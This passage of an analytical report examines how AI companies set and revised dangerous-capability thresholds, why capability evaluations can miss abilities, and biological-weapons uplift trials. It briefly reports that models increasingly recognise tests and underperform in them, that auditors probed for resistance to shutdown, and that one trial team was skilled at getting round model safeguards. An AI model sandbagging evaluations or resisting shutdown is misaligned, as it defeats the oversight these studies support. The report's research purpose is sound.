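The rules assume that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute. Only then can an evaluator infer from a model passing half of a set of tasks that it is a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. But a particular dangerous skill might jump even while a model's general skill at predicting text rises steadily. If a model goes from useless to competent at some harmful task within a single doubling of effective compute, evaluators get almost no warning. Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024)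 that "ideally" the growth would be smooth and that it hoped to make precise predictions in future. It also wrote that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the next generation unusually hard to anticipate.

The buffer also has to cover under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out everything a model can do. If the evaluators' methods miss improvements worth a doubling of effective compute, the real buffer is threefold, which is less than the fourfold gap between tests. A model could then show no warning signs on one test and reach a dangerous level before the next. Anthropic tried to prevent this by requiring the best elicitation methods it knew, and by counting an ability as present if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring it out. But it conceded in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a model can do. In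 2024 it added that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit an ability from training the model to have it.

Nobody had tested a model at the dangerous level, so nobody could measure $D$. The factor of six was a design goal, and Anthropic could not check whether its tests met it.

Thirteen months later, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. According to the changelog in Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

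Anthropic also demoted the autonomous replication threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It now believed that replication at the level it had originally described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. By its own later judgment, the best-specified threshold in the 2023 policy had been too cautious. Setting a threshold too low is safer than setting it too high, but the company had set this one without a good idea of where the danger began.

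### How the companies chose the levels

Anthropic gave reasons for the numbers in its autonomy test. It counted one success in ten as a pass because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved a lot with little effort. The $1,000 budget was roughly what eight hours of an expert's work would cost. Anthropic set the pass mark at 50% to create the safety buffer, and set the buffer at six because it had to be larger than four. These are sensible reasons for a test design, but they don't connect a score to any probability or amount of harm.

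OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave qualitative arguments for their thresholds. OpenAI published a rationale for each level. For example, it rated help for people with basic training as high risk because it would make these weapons accessible to many more people. Google DeepMind's researchers traced the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then asked what minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in any of them. Both approaches start with the threat, as a good evaluation should. But the resulting thresholds rely on phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" and "significantly enabling a non-expert", and two careful evaluators could easily disagree on whether a given result qualifies.

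Fixing a number in advance avoids some of that disagreement. Anthropic explained in May 2024 that it specified test results beforehand so that commercial pressure would not lead it to relax its standards later, although this might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". That trade-off is reasonable. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also somewhat arbitrary, but much better than asking each driver to judge what is safe. However, traffic engineers know roughly how deaths rise with speed, while AI companies had no comparable estimate of how harm rises with test scores.

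Industries with a longer record of catastrophic accidents use numerical limits on risk. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers use the failure rates of a design's parts to estimate whether the design meets such limits.

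Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to bring AI closer to this approach. For each type of attack, they calculate expected annual harm as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all the types of attack.

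For hacking, they could fill in the formula roughly. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and supplied most of the other values from their own judgment. On their central guesses, to keep a model that can carry out a whole network intrusion from adding more than $1 billion of harm a year, its developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. The 1.5% could easily be wrong by a large factor, but critics can see which assumption to dispute, which is harder with a threshold like "meaningful assistance".

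Nearly three years after Anthropic first set a biological weapons threshold, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive one from expected harm. They found the evidence too thin to support any number.

They also found that companies still set their thresholds in an "ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and that outsiders often couldn't verify or compare them. OpenAI based its hacking threshold on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind based its threshold on how much harm would result, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic had no hacking threshold at all. They cite a count by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that nine of 12 published safety policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

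Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, calling the companies' approaches fragmented and many of the thresholds only weakly connected to empirical evidence. Their comparison also suggests that adding a number is not enough. Magic, a small AI developer, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. This is more precise than most, but someone would still need to work out how much such an attack costs with and without the model.

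Anterola and colleagues propose a hacking threshold that outsiders could check more easily. Testers would run each model on a simulated corporate network where a full intrusion takes 32 steps. A company would add safeguards once its model could complete the intrusion at all. No model released before 2026 had completed it. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

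The proposal still has some of the old problems. Ten runs are so few that two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of that interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run can still decide the result. Models also succeed more often when they get more computing power, with no sign of levelling off, so testers would have to agree on a computing budget, which a rich attacker could exceed.

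### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. Anthropic worried that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could, and Kaplan said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

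Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a positive test result triggered action. In May 2024 the company said it would instead either demonstrate that a model lacked the dangerous abilities or act as if the model had them. Its October 2024 revision replaced the tests specified in advance with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A company that learned nothing from its evaluations could carry on under the old policy, but under the revised one it couldn't make that case and had to add safeguards.

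Anthropic had an inconclusive result, chose the stricter protections, and said openly that the decision was provisional. This is the best evidence that companies did not simply treat immature tests as proof of safety. *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that Anthropic's policy allowed it to use a higher standard "than we are sure is needed", and that it might remove the protections if it later found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

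Several things made caution easier in this case. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the safeguards before any of its models needed them, so they were ready. The company later described their cost as reasonable. Anthropic could also still release the model, since ASL-3 required better security and stronger barriers against misuse but not a halt. Nobody had yet seen what Anthropic would do with an inconclusive result if the required safeguards did not exist.

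Anthropic had also been changing its obligations as the threshold drew near. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that the next limit would always be in place. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds at each upgrade. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around a model's safeguards, were more likely to lead to biological misuse than theft was. This may well be right, but the company was deciding its own obligations in the month they took effect.

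### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as Version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds, but that it was often very unsure whether they had passed them. It wrote that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers".

Anthropic called the result a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Slower studies, including a laboratory trial it supported, had not resolved the question either.

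This uncertainty hurt Anthropic's attempts to persuade others more than its own safeguards. When the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had good reason to add protections, as it did with Claude Opus 4. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to get rival companies and governments to act. Being unable to rule out a danger is a weak argument for asking competitors to adopt the same protections or legislatures to require them.

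The new version also dropped the promise to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, has called the pause an implied commitment. "Implied" seems too weak, because Anthropic wrote in the original text, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures".

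Anthropic had always allowed an exception, though. In 2023 it covered extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state whose AI development threatened catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened it to cover a rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change besides the ambiguous tests, the first of which was competition. In Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". Google DeepMind had similarly written that its framework would protect society only if all relevant organisations did as much, and OpenAI considered other developers' behaviour when assessing its own risks.

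The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth, while discussions of safety had made little headway at the US federal level. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers and thought that doing so would probably need help from national security agencies.

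Immature evaluation contributed to the change, but probably wasn't enough to cause it alone. A clear positive result from better tests might have helped persuade governments, but it would have forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. A clear negative result would have let the company keep its promise without pausing. If Anthropic was unwilling to fall behind its rivals, the promise was at risk whatever the evaluators found.

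The reasoning about competition is also convenient for a company that sells AI models. It was hard to test because no leading developer had tried a long pause to see what the others would do.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) giving their own views, wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative" but that they became more positive as they studied the policy. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved others to act, and they doubted that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

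But they preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, because they thought the alternatives were worse. It could have kept the promise and paused, which they had already considered unlikely, or kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk even when they added a lot. They welcomed the two documents that Anthropic now promised to publish, a list of safety goals and a regular report on the overall risk from its models, although the company would still largely be assessing its own work. They also noted that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

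Their argument is persuasive if one agrees that Anthropic was never going to pause. But, as they acknowledged, anyone who relied on the promise has less reason to rely on the next one.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still has capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models.

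The threshold no longer has a test attached to it. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that the risk is under control, but concedes that they may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

A newer threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research itself, has been just as hard to define. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, with AI's own work as a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective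 compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. The company has to judge how much of any increase is due to AI rather than to extra staff or hardware, and no test of a single model can show that.

Anthropic now commits to delaying its work in two situations, both involving models at this level. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause. The chief executive and the employee responsible for carrying out the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument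 that other companies' models are already dangerous.

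## How much capability could the tests miss?

To establish that its model is below a capability threshold, a company has to show that the model lacks some ability. But a model may fail a test partly because of the testers' methods, so its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

Suppose testers can choose among many methods of elicitation, each a particular combination of prompt, tools, attempts and extra training. Let $s(m)$ be the model's score with method $m$. The testers try a set of methods $T$ and report the best score. An attacker will try another set, $A$. The testers' score is an upper limit on what the attacker can achieve only if

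$$\max_{m \in T} s(m) \ge \max_{m \in A} s(m).$$

The testers need to have found a method at least as good as the attacker's best, and they can't tell from the score alone whether they have.

### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply this problem to the arguments companies make for the safety of their models. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. They wrote that such arguments often rest on two premises:

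1. If a model doesn't show a dangerous ability in testing, it probably can't cause harm with that ability.
2. Before a model becomes dangerous, testers will see weaker "precursor" abilities, which give them time to act.

They reject the first premise because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a model has shown its best performance. Further training, better tools and new techniques can make a model succeed at tasks it used to fail. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might still learn the missing skills during the task. They reject the second premise because a precursor and the dangerous ability may both depend on a third factor and so appear at the same time. They conclude that evaluators cannot overcome these limits as long as they infer abilities from behaviour.

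But Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. There, evaluators only have to worry about what people can get out of a model, so a model's failure on a test is meaningful if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. Testers can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. They lose these advantages if the company publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, and that the evaluations of the time did not meet the condition of better elicitation.

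*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, is more optimistic about this approach. It proposes that a developer replace the people and models it doesn't trust with stand-ins that are at least as dangerous, and see how much harm the stand-ins can do. This works best when the circumstances of a release stay the same. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, which may later greatly improve a published model. It suggests that developers forecast such improvements and keep repeating the elicitation.

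Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed search can't prove that an ability is absent, but their claim that it isn't strong evidence on its own seems too sweeping. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the testers searched and how much further effort usually improves results. If a well-equipped team spends months on a model without finding an ability, an amateur with the same model is unlikely to find it.

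This reply doesn't work for a model that acts on its own, because it could use abilities that no human tester had found. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that behaviour in tests gives no upper bound on ability unless the model cooperates. Models may recognise tests or underperform in them, and the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

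### Prompts and formats

Small changes in wording can hide some of a model's ability. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published the month after the company's first safety policy took effect, describes problems with MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%. That is small compared with the 76-point swings that Apollo Research cited for open-source models, but MMLU is one of the simplest kinds of evaluation.

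A standard format doesn't solve the problem, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. Anthropic trained its Claude models on a particular conversation layout, but Stanford's HELM, a suite of tests for comparing models, used the same prompts for every company's models and so didn't use that layout. Anthropic said this gave a misleading impression of Claude's performance. Evaluators have reason to keep the prompt constant when they want a fair comparison, but to tailor it when they want to know the most a model can do.

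Anthropic also described an outside audit by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The auditors looked for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, and withheld some details of their tests from Anthropic to protect the audit's integrity. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. It called getting a model to perform near its limits "a fundamentally difficult research endeavor" and wrote that most of the expertise was inside AI companies. The people best able to find a dangerous ability therefore often work for the company that would have to act on the finding.

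A model can also get a reassuring result without answering the test's questions. Some of Anthropic's models scored zero on a measure of social bias, the ideal result, and the team took this as progress. Then a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they weren't.

### Tools

Glazunov and Brand (2024) made the best-known measurement of how much capability a test can miss when models lack tools. They work at Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in software, and they reran part of CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of security tests for language models. Meta's researchers had found that no model did very well and concluded that models weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states". But when Meta tested whether models could find flaws in small programs, a model had to reply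 with only an answer. It couldn't write out its reasoning, use software tools or correct a near miss.

Glazunov and Brand built a system called Naptime that allowed all of these and checked each solution automatically. They also repeated the original tests for comparison. On one of the two groups of tests, where 1.00 is a perfect score, they got these results:

| Model | Original set-up, 1 attempt | Original set-up, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
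|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had published a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the same model's score went from near the bottom of the scale to the top. Barnett and Thiergart cite this case and describe the 0.05 as the model exploiting 5% of the flaws. If anything, this overstates the model's original result, because the tests give partial credit and all the successes that Glazunov and Brand saw in the original set-up were partial.

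Better tools hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of OpenAI's models here, but greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results. Someone who tried the tools only on the older model would have concluded that they made little difference. Prompts mattered too. Naptime's prompt did not tell the models that they needed to find a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

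On the other group of tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Some of that rise overstated what the models could do, because a number of the tasks had a much easier solution that their designers hadn't intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the best score over 20 attempts was 0.58. The original scoring had also understated the models' ability by missing real successes. A more reliable way of detecting them raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the corrected tests from 0.12 to 0.26, with no other help.

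Glazunov and Brand still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect the daily work of security researchers. Every task in the benchmark contained a flaw to find, whereas real research involves working out where to look in a large system. Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo was too low by a factor of 20, yet its practical conclusion may have been about right for mid-2024. But a company that had set a threshold of 0.50 on this benchmark and relied on Meta's score would have wrongly concluded that the model fell below it.

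### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds on a fraction $p$ of single attempts will succeed at least once in $n$ independent attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, this is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. A model with a reported success rate of 10% may therefore give a user who tries ten times what they want about two times in three.

The calculation assumes that the user can tell which attempt succeeded and that the attempts are independent. Recognizing a success is easy when a program either runs or doesn't, but much harder when checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work. Independence fails if there are tasks the model never solves, because retrying doesn't help with those. So if the 10% is an average over many tasks, ten attempts can give anything from 10% to 65%.

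Naptime's results lie between these extremes. On the corrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22 with one attempt. The formula predicts 0.92 for ten attempts, but the model scored 0.51, presumably because it couldn't solve some tasks with any number of attempts.

Rare successes are the most worrying, because testers are unlikely to see them. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 99% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

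### Extra training and improvements after release

In March 2024 METR measured how much further training, better prompts and more tools improve AI agents. It gave agents built on OpenAI's models 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering questions with the help of the web. GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's June 2023 version, with the same simple tools, succeeded 30% of the time. This improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the success rate only to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

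This is some of the best early evidence that failing a test can show that a model lacks a capability. Once a company has trained a model well and testers have given it basic tools, further work by a small team may not improve its performance much. The result probably differs from Naptime's because METR's simplest agent could already reason and run commands. However, METR could train the models further only through OpenAI's own service, and its tasks weren't dangerous. Companies have less reason to train their models for dangerous tasks, so further work may improve performance more on those. Two popular open-source agents also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one on the same model, so an evaluator who uses a ready-made agent can easily underestimate a model.

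Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to compare many such improvements on a single scale. They sorted the improvements into five types: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for extra training. For each improvement, they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with computing power $C$ does as well with the improvement as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the gain is $C'/C$.

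For example, OpenAI researchers had a small model write 100 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. The small model then beat a model that had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 26. Training the judge took about 0.05% as much computing power as training the original model. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above five, and some were above 20. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model.

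The paper reports no new experiments and places little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers also tend to publish techniques that work, on the tasks where they work best. The gains are specific to particular tasks, so giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic but not its chemistry. Even so, the estimates are worrying for a company relying on a sixfold safety buffer, as Anthropic was at the time. A single overlooked technique with a gain of 20 on a dangerous task would use up the buffer. Anthropic's rule about abilities that inexpensive further work could bring out would cover most of these techniques, but only after someone had thought of them.

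Training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so few organisations can do it, but many people can afford to improve an existing model after its release. Davidson and colleagues point out that they may do so in ways nobody anticipated. A company can retest a hosted model and add safeguards, but it can't recall weights it has published.

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments, Anthropic wrote that techniques such as prompting and extra training made it "impossible to guarantee" that its tests brought out all of a model's relevant abilities. In the same post, it promised to "demonstrate" that dangerous abilities were absent or act as if they were present. It must therefore have meant something less than a guarantee, and it had not yet worked out how much less. It hoped to make "more precise and principled claims" about sufficient elicitation in later versions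 of its policy.

### What the UK institute learned

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, had a strong reason to take elicitation seriously because it was testing other organisations' models under time pressure. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review of roughly its first year, AISI wrote that the science of evaluation was too "nascent" for independent evaluators to certify a model as safe. It also wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit nearly as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might.

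AISI asked companies for the kind of access and testing time the UK government had recommended in October 2023. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the staff who knew each model best, much the same help Anthropic had wished it could give its auditors. Its quick automated tests took a few days, while full expert red-teaming and studies with human users could take several weeks.

AISI planned to run the quick tests first and follow up with the slower ones if the results were surprising or worrying. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it makes false negatives more serious, because if a quick test misses an ability, nobody runs the thorough test that might have found it. AISI acknowledged this problem and listed how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones as an open question. It had also found that scores varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity,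 so a low score in one area did not mean the model would score low in another.

Testers can also overestimate a model. If they adjust a prompt until the model passes a particular set of questions, the prompt may suit only those questions. AISI therefore kept the tasks it used for elicitation separate from those it used for the final score. It also wrote its test plans and draft reports before getting access to a model.

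In July 2025 AISI still described elicitation as "part science, part craft". Its teams had spent two months agreeing on a common checklist because existing methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models or tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers basic experimental design, recording failures as well as successes, and fixing obvious faults in prompts and tools. It also suggests matching the elicitation effort to the attacker. A novice may never build the elaborate tools that bring out a model's best performance, though someone else might build and share them.

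### Elicitation in 2026

By 2026, limits on how much computing power a model could use during a test had become a major reason that tests underestimated capability. Testers usually set these limits in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limits had little effect on results for older models, which soon got stuck. In METR's 2024 experiment, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task.

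Newer models can keep making progress for much longer than older ones. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models released up to November 2025 far larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. Testing costs more because it requires many tasks and repeated attempts at each.

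AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. Its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and it had tested only hacking tasks. AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, also covered mathematics, software engineering and healthcare. It estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete at least 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI has put the longest task in this set at 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation.

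Fixed limits also made progress look slower, because newer models made better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper on this work, recommends that evaluators report a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single number.

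With such a curve, testers can partly check whether they stopped too soon, which they couldn't do in 2024. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is too low. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But on the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no levelling off among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Even a flat curve shows only that more of the same effort won't help. A better tool or prompt could still raise the score, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo.

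Other researchers have proposed using fewer tasks and searching harder for a model's limits. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need many tasks to estimate a model's average performance, but not to find the best it can do. With only a few tasks, a person can step in when an agent meets a refusal, a broken server or a test meant to keep out bots, and see how far the agent gets without that obstacle. However, the results are harder to repeat and compare.

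Published research often omits even basic test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the papers available in full that tested models able to reason at length before answering, only 21% stated whether this feature was on. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best available at the time, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. These papers are not dangerous-capability evaluations, but a policymaker who reads them to learn what AI can't do will often be misled.

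Government institutes had got further. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued shared guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends dividing test questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Under the guidance, evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way but may tailor the prompts to each model when they want its best performance, which deals with the problem Anthropic had with HELM. They should also record every change they try and whether safeguards were on.

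This is progress towards an agreed protocol, the first condition for an established test. But the network left open whether cheaper, lower-compute versions of a test count as good practice, although outside evaluators are often short of money. The guidance also covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves red-teaming, expert assessments, studies of human uplift and most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents, and doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

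## Did the biological tests measure real danger?

Better elicitation makes a score more accurate, but an accurate score may still not measure danger. A model could get its best possible result on a biology test and still be little use to a terrorist. Biological weapons are a good case for studying this problem of validity because most early safety thresholds covered them and researchers have tested the risk in several ways.

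The feared event is an attack in which someone uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon and kill large numbers of people. The attacker would have to make a plan, get hold of materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the weapon, all without attracting the attention of the police. Evaluators use three kinds of test, and each leaves out part of this:

- Question sets measure what a model knows. They are quick and cheap, but nobody has to do anything with the answers.
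- Written uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, often by asking both groups for a plan. They include a human user, but nobody carries out the plan.
- Laboratory trials make the same comparison while people do a harmless version of the practical work. They come closest to the feared event, but the researchers supply the laboratory and the materials.

Evaluators can't check any of these tests against real biological attacks because there have been so few. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. Those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each. Walsh, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2024, knew of no reported case of biological misuse involving AI.

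### Two trials in January 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran their study for RAND. They assembled 12 teams of three researchers, who played attackers in four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult bent on global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from summer 2023, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight experts then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four of them for biological feasibility, $B$, and four for operational feasibility, $O$. The overall viability score was

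$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}.$$

An attack has to work on both counts, and this formula lowers the score of a plan that is good on only one. Scores of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The experts considered none of the teams' plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but said they had not measured how far beyond.

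The choice of people seemed to matter more than access to a model. RAND added three teams, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of all 15 teams. The third was skilled at getting round models' safeguards and came first, with a score of 5.24. But its members owed their biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts marked their plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

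The study is also a weak test of the models' capabilities, because one model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to ordinary search engines. RAND was therefore partly measuring that model's safeguards.

OpenAI dealt with refusals better in its own trial, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (31 January 2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists with access got a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students got the ordinary one.

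Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. An outside expert who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, and a second expert checked the grades. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though some of that may be only because language models write long answers. GPT-4 didn't save people any time.

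None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Critics soon challenged OpenAI's statistics. OpenAI had applied the Bonferroni correction, which is used because a researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find a few large differences by chance. It divides the usual 5% threshold for significance by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons the threshold for each is 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and not applied the correction.

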